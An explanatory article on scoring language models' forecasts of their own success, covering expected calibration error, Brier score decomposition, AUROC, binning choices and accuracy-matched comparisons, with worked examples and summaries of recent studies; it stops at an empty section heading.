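# Expected calibration error and advance predictions of task success in language models

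## How a model's forecast of its own success is scored

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies. Machine learning researchers devised it for classifiers, which sort items such as images or medical records into categories and attach a probability to each choice. They now also apply it to large language models, which can state how likely they are to get something right when asked. If a model gives a 70% chance of success to each task in a large batch and passes 70% of them, it is well *calibrated* at that level. ECE is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual success rate across all levels.

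These estimates matter most when attempts take a lot of time and computation. Many language models now work as agents, pursuing a task over many steps by running commands or browsing the web, and a failed run wastes all the work put into it. In *Blind Spots* (2026), Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary point out that an agent that could estimate its chances well could decide how many steps to give a task, or pass it to a stronger model. Developers seldom publish calibration results, though. For *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families and found results on dozens of other benchmarks but none on calibration.

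### Asking before and asking after

An *advance estimate* is the probability of success a model states before it attempts a task. *After-the-fact confidence* is the probability it gives that an answer it has already produced is correct. The two differ in when the model is asked and what information it has by then. Both are usually *verbal confidence*, which the model writes out in its reply. Researchers can also infer confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to each token (the word fragments it generates), from its internal activations or from its choices. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense caution that such signals can disagree within a single model.

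In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asks a model for its confidence both before and after it solves a problem. The model is first shown only the problem and gives its likelihood of solving it, from 0 to 100%, under the instruction "Do not solve it at all". It then solves the problem in response to a separate prompt. Finally, Kale shows it the problem with its own answer and asks for the probability that the answer is correct. Only this last estimate can take account of a slip in the written solution, since the first is made before a solution exists. According to Kale, most earlier work collected confidence only after the answer.

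Testing a model's advance estimate requires a *predict-then-perform design*, in which the experimenter collects the estimate, has the model attempt the task, and scores the estimate against the outcome. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) used this design in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* with 1,140 Python programming tasks, asking for the estimate and the solution separately.

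It is hard to ensure that a model estimates its chance of success before it solves the task. A reasoning model works through many intermediate steps before its visible reply, and on a short coding problem those hidden steps can contain the entire solution. If they do, any estimate that follows is confidence in a finished solution, even if the experimenter asked for a forecast. Barkan and colleagues therefore restricted this experiment to models without such reasoning, or with the reasoning budget set to zero. The problem is smaller for tasks that require many steps on a computer, because a model cannot complete them by reasoning alone. Suvarna and colleagues used such tasks and had the model make each estimate from the task description, before it issued any commands.

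### From a diagram to a single number

An experiment on $n$ tasks gives a stated probability $p_i$ and an outcome $y_i$ for each task, where $y_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Calibration can only be assessed over groups of tasks, because a single outcome is very little evidence for or against an estimate. For example, a failure after a 70% estimate does not refute the estimate, since three in ten such tasks should fail.

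The usual way to show calibration is a *reliability diagram*, which groups tasks by their stated probability into $M$ bins of equal width between 0 and 1 (ten is common). For each bin $B_m$, the diagram plots the share of tasks the model passed, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, against the mean stated probability, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the model passed fewer tasks in that bin than it forecast.

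ECE condenses the diagram. Take the vertical distance of each point from the diagonal, drop the sign, weight it by the share of all tasks in that bin, and add up:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of tasks in the bin. Suppose a model gives 75% to 20 tasks and passes 12 of them, and gives 25% to another 80 and passes 20. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is $0.2 \times 0.15 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.03$. The weights matter because the diagram itself does not show how many cases lie behind each point, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues noted in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). An alarming gap may rest on three tasks. (The result also depends on where the bin edges fall, which can distort comparisons between models.)

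Grouping forecasts by stated probability goes back to meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, sorted 85 rain forecasts into five classes by stated probability and tabulated how often it rained in each. It rained about half the time when forecasters had given a probability of 80% or more. A reliability diagram is a plot of such a table. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht defined ECE in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) as a measure of distance from the ideal diagram, calculated over ten bins. Later work tends to cite their 2015 conference paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, which repeats the definition. In 2017, Guo and colleagues used ECE as their main measure when they showed that modern image classifiers were more accurate than an older network but highly overconfident.

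Naeini and colleagues reported ECE alongside a separate measure of how well a classifier told the two classes apart. In one of their simulations, a support vector machine classifier separated the classes perfectly and still had an ECE of 0.14. A forecaster can therefore rank every case correctly and still assign the wrong probabilities. The opposite failure, in which the probabilities are well calibrated but don't separate likely successes from likely failures, is a bigger problem for advance estimates. Detecting it requires scores other than ECE.

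### Ranking, bias and squared error

*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher estimates to successes than to failures. Its usual measure is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a plot used in signal detection, but a simpler definition gives the same number: the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. To compute it, pair every success with every failure:

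$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs with the success higher} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, identify AUROC with the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney statistic, a long-established way to compare two groups by rank. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Giving half credit for ties matters when estimates are verbal, since a model may give the same round number to dozens of tasks. Because only the order counts, a model could halve every estimate without changing its AUROC.

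*Overconfidence* is the mean stated probability of success minus the actual success rate. If a model's stated probabilities average 80% and it succeeds on 55% of its attempts, its overconfidence is 25 percentage points. A negative value means that its stated probabilities were too low on average. The success rate over all attempts in a test is the *base rate*.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

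$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who is always certain and correct scores 0, and one who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. Brier's original version, for weather forecasts, added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its scores ran from 0 to 2, twice the modern values.

Brier's worry was a practical one. Under many systems of marking, a forecaster could do better by playing the system than by writing down an honest opinion. Squared error removes the temptation, and a line of algebra shows how. If a task has a true chance $q$ of success and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is

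$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only $(p-q)^2$, which is smallest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) defines a rule as proper if stating the true probability minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. Scoring a forecast only by whether it falls on the correct side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% then get the same score.

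A forecaster who must give the same probability every time does best by giving the base rate $r$, which yields a Brier score of $r(1-r)$. This baseline is surprisingly hard to beat. Suvarna and colleagues tested three models on 100 terminal tasks, and the best calibrated, the open-weights model GLM-5.2, had a Brier score of 0.21. It passed 72.8% of its attempts, so forecasting 72.8% for every task would have given a better score, about 0.198.

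Comparing GLM-5.2 with the constant forecast is a little unfair, since nobody knows the base rate before the test. The model was also overconfident by 13 points, which alone explains why it scored worse. Lowering every estimate by 0.13 would reduce its Brier score by the square of that amount, $0.13^2 \approx 0.017$, to about 0.193. Given the rounding in the published figures, that is roughly the same as the constant forecast's score. The estimates may have carried some information about which tasks were harder, but the score gives little evidence of it.

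### Two forecasters and a hundred tasks

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks. Forecaster A gives each task a 60% chance of success. Forecaster B gives 50 of the tasks a 90% chance, and the model passes 40 of them. B gives the other 50 a 30% chance, and the model passes 20.

All of A's forecasts fall into one bin, where the mean estimate and the success rate are both 60%, so A's ECE is zero. B's forecasts fall into two bins, each holding half the tasks. The model passed 80% of the tasks in the upper bin, where the forecast was 90%, and 40% of those in the lower bin, where the forecast was 30%. The gap is 0.10 in each bin, so B's ECE is 0.10. Neither forecaster is overconfident on average, since both have a mean estimate of 60%, which equals the overall success rate.

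The AUROC compares all $60 \times 40 = 2{,}400$ pairs of a success and a failure, counting each tie as half. A ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. B gives the success a higher forecast in $40 \times 30 = 1{,}200$ pairs and ties in $40 \times 10 + 20 \times 30 = 1{,}000$, so its AUROC is $1{,}700 / 2{,}400$, or about 0.71.

A's Brier score is $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. B's squared errors are 0.01 for each of 40 tasks, 0.81 for each of 10, 0.49 for each of 20 and 0.09 for each of 30. They add up to 21 over 100 tasks, so B's Brier score is 0.21.

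| Score | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.21 |

B's forecasts are more useful than A's, even though A has a perfect ECE and B does not. Suppose a pass earns a dollar and a failure loses one. A's forecasts give no reason to treat tasks differently, so the sensible policy is to attempt all of them, for a net gain of 20 dollars. With B's forecasts, one attempts only the tasks marked 90% and gains 30 dollars.

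It is well known that a forecaster can get a perfect ECE by always giving the same confidence, even though this doesn't separate successes from failures. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of ten pictures, seven of them of cats. A program that answers "cat" with 70% confidence every time has an ECE of zero. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about language models, so it reports ECE together with the Brier score and AUROC.

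### What ECE leaves out of the Brier score

The Brier score ranks A and B in the right order because it contains a term that ECE lacks. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, separated the score into three parts, improving on an earlier split by Sanders from 1963. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out the result for forecasts that take only a few distinct values. Let $n_k$ be the number of tasks that received the value $P_k$, let $\bar{o}_k$ be the share of those that the model passed, and let $\bar{o}$ be the base rate. Then

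$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar{o}_k - P_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between forecast and observed frequency, so lower values are better. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates spread around the base rate. Higher resolution lowers the Brier score, because separating likely successes from unlikely ones is useful whatever probabilities the forecaster assigns to the groups. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. A weather forecaster cannot change it, but a model that forecasts its own success does so by becoming more or less capable, so Brier scores from models with different success rates are not directly comparable.

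For A the sum is $0 - 0 + 0.24 = 0.24$. For B it is $0.01 - 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21$, because B's imperfect labels add 0.01 and its sorting subtracts 0.04.

Siegert also shows how to get these figures without the formula, which makes their meaning clearer. Correcting B's labels in hindsight, so that 90% becomes 80% and 30% becomes 40%, lowers the Brier score by 0.01 to 0.20. That drop is the reliability term. The resolution is the 0.04 difference between the Brier scores of the corrected forecast and the constant one.

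ECE corresponds to reliability. Both start from the same gaps, but reliability averages their squares and ECE averages their absolute values, which is why B has a reliability of 0.01 and an ECE of 0.10. Over the same groups, reliability is never smaller than the square of ECE. ECE does not include resolution. In the terms of *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019), a forecaster who always predicts the average has zero ECE and zero resolution. ECE is therefore not a proper scoring rule in any useful sense. B with corrected labels has a Brier score of 0.20 and A, whose forecasts do not distinguish between tasks, has 0.24, but both have an ECE of zero.

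Murphy's formula is exact when all forecasts in a group are identical. If a bin mixes forecasts of 71% and 78%, the formula's three parts no longer add up precisely to the Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe half a century of attempts to fix this. When a model writes its estimates as numbers, one can often avoid the problem by grouping tasks by the exact number it wrote.

ECE does not measure discrimination, which has misled researchers in real studies. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a method for correcting image classifiers' probabilities that an earlier study had ranked best on a variant of ECE. On average across seven networks classifying photographs into 100 categories, the method cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score by more than nine tenths, but it also removed about four fifths of the discrimination part, Resin's counterpart to resolution.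 Accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%, and the Brier score more than doubled. The earlier study had reported neither accuracy nor any proper score, so its results did not show the damage.

Kale asked two language models to estimate in advance their chances of solving each of 500 mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of 0.188 and GPT-5.4 had one of 0.381. But Claude's AUROC was 0.500, with a margin of error of about 0.09, so its estimates gave no sign of separating the problems it would solve from the rest. GPT-5.4 reached 0.719, much like forecaster B. Unlike B, GPT-5.4 also had the worse Brier score, 0.366 against 0.231. The uncertainty term of the Brier score can never exceed 0.25, so miscalibration added at least 0.116 more to GPT-5.4's score than its ability to separate the problems subtracted. Taken at face value, its estimates were less accurate than a constant estimate of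 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

Which of the two sets of estimates is better depends on what the user can do with them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as less useful in deployment than calibration because it ignores whether the stated probabilities match actual success rates. This holds for someone who must act on an estimate of 90% with no track record to consult. An operator who has kept the results of past attempts on similar tasks can correct the calibration by relabelling the estimates, much as B's were relabelled above. Relabelling cannot create discrimination, however, because estimates that are the same for every task provide no basis for ranking the tasks.

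### When ECE is overconfidence under another name

ECE and overconfidence both come from the gaps in the bins. Overconfidence adds the gaps with their signs, so that errors in opposite directions cancel, and ECE adds them without. Since the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\Bigr| = |\text{overconfidence}|$$

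The two sides are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. B's bins err in opposite directions, with forecasts 0.10 too high in one and 0.10 too low in the other, so B has an ECE of 0.10 but no overconfidence. If the model had passed only 10 of the tasks that B marked 30%, the forecasts in both bins would have been 0.10 too high, and ECE and overconfidence would both have been 0.10.

Language models often overestimate their success. Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested did so on the Python tasks, as did all three models in the terminal experiments of Suvarna and colleagues. A model that is overconfident on average can still be underconfident in some bins, but if its ECE equals the gap between its mean confidence and its success rate, no bin is underconfident. The two match almost exactly in *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks that collected confidence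 as the work went on. Halfway through, mean confidence was 77.05% and the success rate was 30.77%, a gap of 46.28 points, and the ECE was 0.4629. By the end, mean confidence had dropped to 64.99%, a gap of 34.22 points, and the ECE was 0.3422.

ECE in that study was in effect the difference between two averages. It improved by 0.12 between the midpoint and the end because mean confidence fell by 12 points. It would have improved by about as much if the agents had lowered every estimate by 12 points without learning anything about which runs were going wrong.

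## Why calibration error can rank models wrongly

A model that is overconfident in every bin can lower its ECE by stating lower probabilities or by passing more tasks. Suppose two models give every task a 95% chance of success. One passes 90% of its tasks and the other passes 60%, so their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.35. The more capable model looks far better calibrated, although both models state the same probability for every task.

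Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue that this makes raw ECE a poor basis for comparing language models. The problem does not depend on a model giving the same number every time. Suppose two models both state $s$ on average for tasks they pass and $f$ for tasks they fail, and differ only in their success rate $r$. As long as every bin is overconfident, ECE equals overconfidence, so

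$$\mathrm{ECE} = \underbrace{rs + (1-r)f}_{\text{mean stated probability}} - \; r \;=\; f - r\,\bigl[1 - (s - f)\bigr]$$

If a model's average predicted chance of success is 90% on tasks it passes and 70% on tasks it fails, each ten-point rise in its success rate lowers its ECE by 0.08. The Brier score also falls, because a failure predicted at 70% adds much more to it than a pass predicted at 90%.

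### Matching models on accuracy

To see how much this matters in practice, Yang and colleagues compared eight pairs of openly available models on five sets of questions, from trivia to graduate-level science. Three pairs consisted of a small model and a larger one from the same family. The other five consisted of a model with extended reasoning and the same model with less reasoning or none. The researchers measured each model's confidence after it had answered, in three ways. They asked the model to state its confidence as a number, they read the probability it assigned to "True" when asked whether its answer was true or false, and they counted how many of ten repeated answers agreed with the first.

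Within a pair, the more accurate model tended to have the lower ECE, and the gap in ECE grew with the gap in accuracy. The correlation between the two gaps was -0.67 over 40 combinations of model pair and question set, with a 95% interval from -0.81 to -0.45. A negative correlation is expected because a higher success rate lowers an overconfident model's ECE even if its confidence stays the same. The correlation does not show whether the stronger models also judged their answers better, so Yang and colleagues recalculated the scores in three ways that remove the difference in accuracy.

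One method reweights the stronger model's results. Each success counts for less and each failure for more, until the weighted success rate equals the weaker model's. Another keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, which was typically 78% of them. In the last, each model rates both models' answers, so that the two are judging the same pool. (This method has no counterpart for advance estimates, which come before any answer exists.)

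The methods can disagree. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters answered 41.4% correctly and the version with 72 billion answered 71.7%. Their stated confidence had these ECEs:

| Comparison | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, unadjusted | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Larger model reweighted to 41.4% accuracy | 0.328 | 0.400 |
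| Only questions with the same outcome | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Both models rate both answers | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model does clearly better on the raw score and when both models rate the same answers. It does clearly worse after reweighting. It is also behind on the questions with shared outcomes, but by only 0.006.

Yang and colleagues made 720 comparisons between a raw ranking and a matched one, counting both ECE and the Brier score. The ranking reversed in 265 (37%). Many of these reversals involved small differences, like the 0.006 above. When the researchers resampled the questions, 122 of the reversals (17% of all comparisons) persisted in at least 95% of the samples. Reversals were generally much rarer when the two models were within ten points of each other in accuracy.

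The effect also appeared on programming problems, where the models estimated what fraction of the tests their code would pass. The larger Qwen2.5 model's raw ECE was 0.080 lower than the smaller model's, but after reweighting it was 0.085 higher.

### What reweighting does to a calibrated model

A reversal shows that the raw ranking was wrong only if the matched comparison is sound. Reweighting has a serious flaw because it can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident without changing its estimates. Suppose a model gives every task a 90% chance of success and passes 90% of them, so its ECE is zero. To lower its success rate to 60%, each success must be weighted by $0.6/0.9 = 2/3$ and each failure by $0.4/0.1 = 4$. The stated probability is still 90%, so the ECE rises to 0.30.

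Reweighting also miscalibrates a calibrated model that varies its estimates, because it multiplies the odds of success by the same factor at every stated probability. In this example the overall odds fall from 9 to 1.5, a factor of one sixth, so every estimate except 0% and 100% becomes too high. Tasks that the model marked 50%, for instance, go from odds of 1 to odds of 1/6, or a success rate of 14%.

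The distortion is large enough to matter in the TriviaQA comparison. A model that stated 71.7% confidence on every question and got 71.7% of them right would have a raw ECE of zero. If reweighting lowered its accuracy to 41.4%, its ECE would be 0.303, nearly as bad as the smaller Qwen2.5's 0.328.

Comparing two models only on tasks where both succeed or both fail can distort the comparison in the other direction. Suppose one model always states 90% and passes 90 tasks out of 100, while another always states 60% and passes 60, all of them among the 90. They share 60 successes and 10 failures, so the success rate on the shared tasks is 86%. On those tasks, the stronger model's ECE is 0.04 and the weaker model's is 0.26. Reweighting to a 60% success rate instead gives 0.30 for the stronger model and zero for the weaker one. The two methods rank the models in opposite orders, even though both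 models are perfectly calibrated on the full set of tasks.

Yang and colleagues come closest to answering this objection when they state the conditions for reweighting. They write that the method is valid if a model's confidence in its successes, and in its failures, would stay comparable as its accuracy changed. A calibrated model cannot meet that condition, because it would have to lower its estimates on tasks it passed less often. They also describe their methods as diagnostic, advise reading the three together, and leave open whether the matched rankings help with practical decisions such as when to abstain. Even so, they recommend reporting the reweighted score by default, which is hard to justify when it can penalize a perfect forecaster by 0.30.

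Someone who acts on a model's stated probabilities has good reason to prefer the raw gap. Of the two models that always state 95%, one overstates its success rate by 5 percentage points and the other by 35. The larger error matters to the user even though both models always state the same probability. One can also argue that the weaker model really is worse calibrated, since a model that passes 60% of its tasks should state about 60%.

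Raw ECE is a poor measure of whether larger or reasoning models are better at recognising their own mistakes. AUROC is a better measure because it compares successes with failures regardless of their proportions. Reweighting the successes and failures does not change it, so it needs no adjustment.

### Favourite numbers

Language models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 use very few of the possible values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and state their confidence along with each answer. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and was right 85% of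 the time when it did.

The confidence number a model states most often directly affects its ECE. Gemini answered 78% of the questions correctly, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout answered 72% correctly. They separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.80. Gemini still had the worse ECE, at 0.15 against 0.13, probably because it stated 100 so often, while Llama 4 Scout most often stated 90. The difference in ECE may have more to do with a habit of writing round numbers than with any judgement about the questions.

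Clustering also makes ECE sensitive to the choice of bins. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. With ten bins, estimates of 90, 95 and 100 fall in the same bin, so estimates that are too low at one value can offset estimates that are too high at another. Going from ten bins to twenty splits each bin in two, which can only reduce this cancellation, so ECE never falls.

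Bins that each hold the same number of answers gave GPT-5.2 an ECE of 0.051 and cut Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.115 to 0.078. Those changes are as large as many of the differences between models, so ECEs from papers that bin differently are not comparable. Equal-sized bins also have a drawback with this kind of data, because if two fifths of a model's estimates are exactly 95, identical estimates have to go into different bins. Grouping answers by the exact estimate avoids this but leaves some groups very small.

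Dai and Wang wanted a measure of discrimination that does not depend on how confident a model is overall, so they adapted *meta-d′* (pronounced "meta-d-prime") from psychology. It measures how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. To compute their version, they choose a threshold for high confidence, find the shares of right and wrong answers above it, convert each share to a position on a standard bell curve, and subtract the position for wrong answers from the position for right answers. If 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong answers are above the threshold, the positions are 0.84 and 0, so meta-d′ is 0.84. A value of zero means confidence carries no information about correctness.

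Psychologists usually compare meta-d′ with d′, which measures performance on the task itself. Dai and Wang calculate both from the confidence reports, so their ratio of the two adds little information beyond meta-d′ itself.

A scale from 0 to 20 gave every model a modestly higher meta-d′ and lower ECE than the usual scale from 0 to 100. For GPT-5.2, meta-d′ rose from 1.84 to 1.92 and ECE fell from 0.08 to 0.05, while accuracy barely changed. A scale from 0 to 20 has 21 values, as many as there are multiples of five from 0 to 100, so a model that already rounds to the nearest five loses no precision by using it.

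Coarser scales did worse, and a scale from 0 to 5 had the lowest meta-d′ for every model. This may be partly because the thresholds for high confidence were 90% and 95% of the way up the scale. On a 0–5 scale, only a 5 meets either threshold.

Models mostly kept rounding their confidence reports when Dai and Wang changed the scale. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the reports were still multiples of five. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence at all, the reports stayed close to 100 and meta-d′ fell for every model.

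### The calibration error of a perfect forecaster

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will almost never have an ECE of zero on a real test. The success rate in each bin varies by chance, and because ECE uses the absolute gap between predicted and actual success rates, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose a perfect forecaster gives estimates for 100 tasks, spread evenly over ten bins, so that each bin holds ten tasks. If the true chance of success in a bin is $p$ and the bin holds $n_b$ tasks, the observed success rate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_b}$. The average distance from $p$, ignoring the sign, is about 0.8 times that:

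$$\text{average gap} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_b}} \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_b}}$$

The expected gap is $0.8\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45/10} \approx 0.13$ for the bin centred on 55% and $0.8\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/10} \approx 0.055$ for the bin centred on 95%. The expected ECE is the average over all ten bins, 0.10. With 1,000 tasks, each bin holds 100, so every expected gap shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, and the expected ECE is 0.03.

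Chance can also favour the less useful of two forecasters. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives all 100 tasks a 60% chance of success fills a single bin and has an expected ECE of $0.8\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/100} \approx 0.04$. For an equally well-calibrated forecaster who separates easy tasks from hard ones, the expected ECE is 0.10. A difference of a few hundredths between two low ECEs therefore means little on a test of 100 tasks, the number that Suvarna and colleagues gave their agents. The problem shrinks as the true calibration error grows. If a model's forecasts are 30 points too high in every bin, chance seldom changes the direction of the gap between forecast and success rate, and the random errors in different bins largely cancel.

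Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating classifiers whose true calibration they knew. They used a version of ECE that squares the gaps, and found the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. In a simulation with forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, a test with fewer than 500 cases could reliably detect only miscalibration above 10%, and detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000.

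Roelofs and colleagues found in simulations that bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased estimates of calibration error than bins of equal width. They based the simulations on image classifiers, whose probabilities vary continuously, so their advice to use equal-count bins may not carry over to language models that give a confidence of 95 for two fifths of the questions.

More data does not always solve the problem. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a theorem on the limits of estimating squared ECE. If forecasts can take any value in some interval around $c$, then every estimation method has some pattern of outcomes on which its average estimate is wrong by at least $c(1-c)/2$, however large the sample. Around a forecast of 50%, that error is at least 0.125, while the squared gap there can be at most 0.25.

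A sample rarely contains two tasks with exactly the same forecast, so we cannot use it to rule out sharp changes in the true success rate between one forecast and the next. In Chatterjee and Barber's example, the true rate alternates between 20 percentage points above the forecast and 20 points below it across narrow ranges of forecasts. The true squared ECE is 0.04. With 25 pairs of these ranges and ten bins, most of the error averages out within the bins, so the binned value would be at most 0.016 even with unlimited data.

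Such a pattern is unlikely in practice, and the theorem does not apply to a model that writes only a couple of dozen different numbers. With enough tasks, one can measure the success rate at each number. For most verbal confidence, the practical obstacle is having too few tasks in the test.

One way to remove the chance component is to subtract an estimate of it. Chatterjee and Barber instead use a method without bins. They sort the cases by forecast, multiply each error (outcome minus forecast) by the error of the next case, and average the products. For a calibrated forecaster, the errors of neighbouring cases are unrelated, so the products average to zero. In their simulations, this average was closer to the true squared ECE than binned estimates were.

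A confidence interval would also help readers judge a small ECE. The usual method is the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the test cases, but Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) show in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* that its intervals miss the true value too often, especially when the calibration error is small. They derive intervals that are valid in large samples. If such an interval includes zero, readers cannot tell from the data whether the model is miscalibrated.

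### One diagram, two signals

Two confidence signals can both have a low ECE, even on a test of adequate size, and still differ greatly in discrimination. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) showed a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, 100 photographs of food and asked it to choose the right name from four. Ferdous recorded the model's stated confidence in each answer and the average probability it had assigned to the answer's tokens. Both were high, and the model was right 99% of the time, so the two reliability diagrams were very similar, with nearly everything close to the top right corner. However, the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for token probability.

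With 99% accuracy on 100 photographs, the model made one mistake, so both AUROCs describe the rank of a single wrong answer. That answer had a lower token probability than about 92% of the right answers, but its stated confidence was about the same as theirs. A test with strong artificial glare is better evidence because the model made about 13 mistakes. The AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for token probability. The gap is smaller and the 95% intervals overlap slightly, but token probability again had the higher AUROC.

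The experiment also shows how accuracy affects ECE within a single model. Average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 image conditions. When Ferdous severely darkened the photographs, accuracy fell to 22% but stated confidence was still 87%, so the ECE of stated confidence rose to 0.65. The ECE of token probability rose to 0.61 and its AUROC fell to 0.62, so token probability no longer gave a useful warning of errors when most answers were wrong. The model's confidence did not adjust as the task got harder, which is roughly what Yang and colleagues' reweighting assumes.

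### Reading confidence from token probabilities

Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal. Some of the disagreement may come from how they measure token probability, which depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this with five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The answer followed the bare question in one measurement and, in another, the full prompt that had produced it, which asked for a best guess and the probability that the guess was correct.

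The average token probability of the same answers was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the full prompt. The full prompt also changed the order of the answers by token probability, raising the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.76. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.70 in both cases. A researcher would therefore conclude that stated confidence discriminates better than token probability if they read the probabilities after the bare question, but worse if they read them after the full prompt.

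The gap in ECE between the two signals shifted by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the gap's average size of 0.304. Counting only clear cases, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set when measured by ECE, and in 8 when measured by AUROC.

Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. When Kim and Kang switched from a prompt that asked only for a short guess to the full prompt, the ECE gap changed by 0.113, and which signal was better never clearly changed. A model given only a bare question may tend to reply in a full sentence, which would make a one-word answer seem improbable even if the model is confident in it. When a model scores its own answers, Kim and Kang recommend reading the token probability under the prompt that produced them. Measured that way, token probability ranked the answers better on average in their tests.

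Which prompt gives the lower ECE also depends on the models' accuracy. Token probabilities were mostly below accuracy after the bare question and always above it after the full prompt. The full prompt therefore gave the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 settings where accuracy was above 50%, and in none of the settings where it was below 50%.

Such comparisons also depend on the benchmark and on whether token probabilities are normalised, according to Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. They tested small open models on several benchmarks under different wordings of the same prompt. On hard questions with ten options, the stated confidence of the five main models was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, and the ECE of stated confidence was 0.29 to 0.58 higher than that of token probability. On easier benchmarks, the difference in ECE was usually small and could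 favour either measure. The ECE of token probability also changed by 0.149 on average depending on whether the probabilities were rescaled so that those of the valid answer options added up to one.

The other choice is how to handle replies that contain no usable number. With one prompt wording, Mistral-7B gave a usable confidence for only 0.2% of the items in a sentiment classification test, although other wordings often worked well. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded any combination of model, benchmark and wording in which fewer than 80% of the replies were usable. If they had included this combination, its ECE would have been calculated from a single reply out of 500.

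## Training models to predict whether they know an answer

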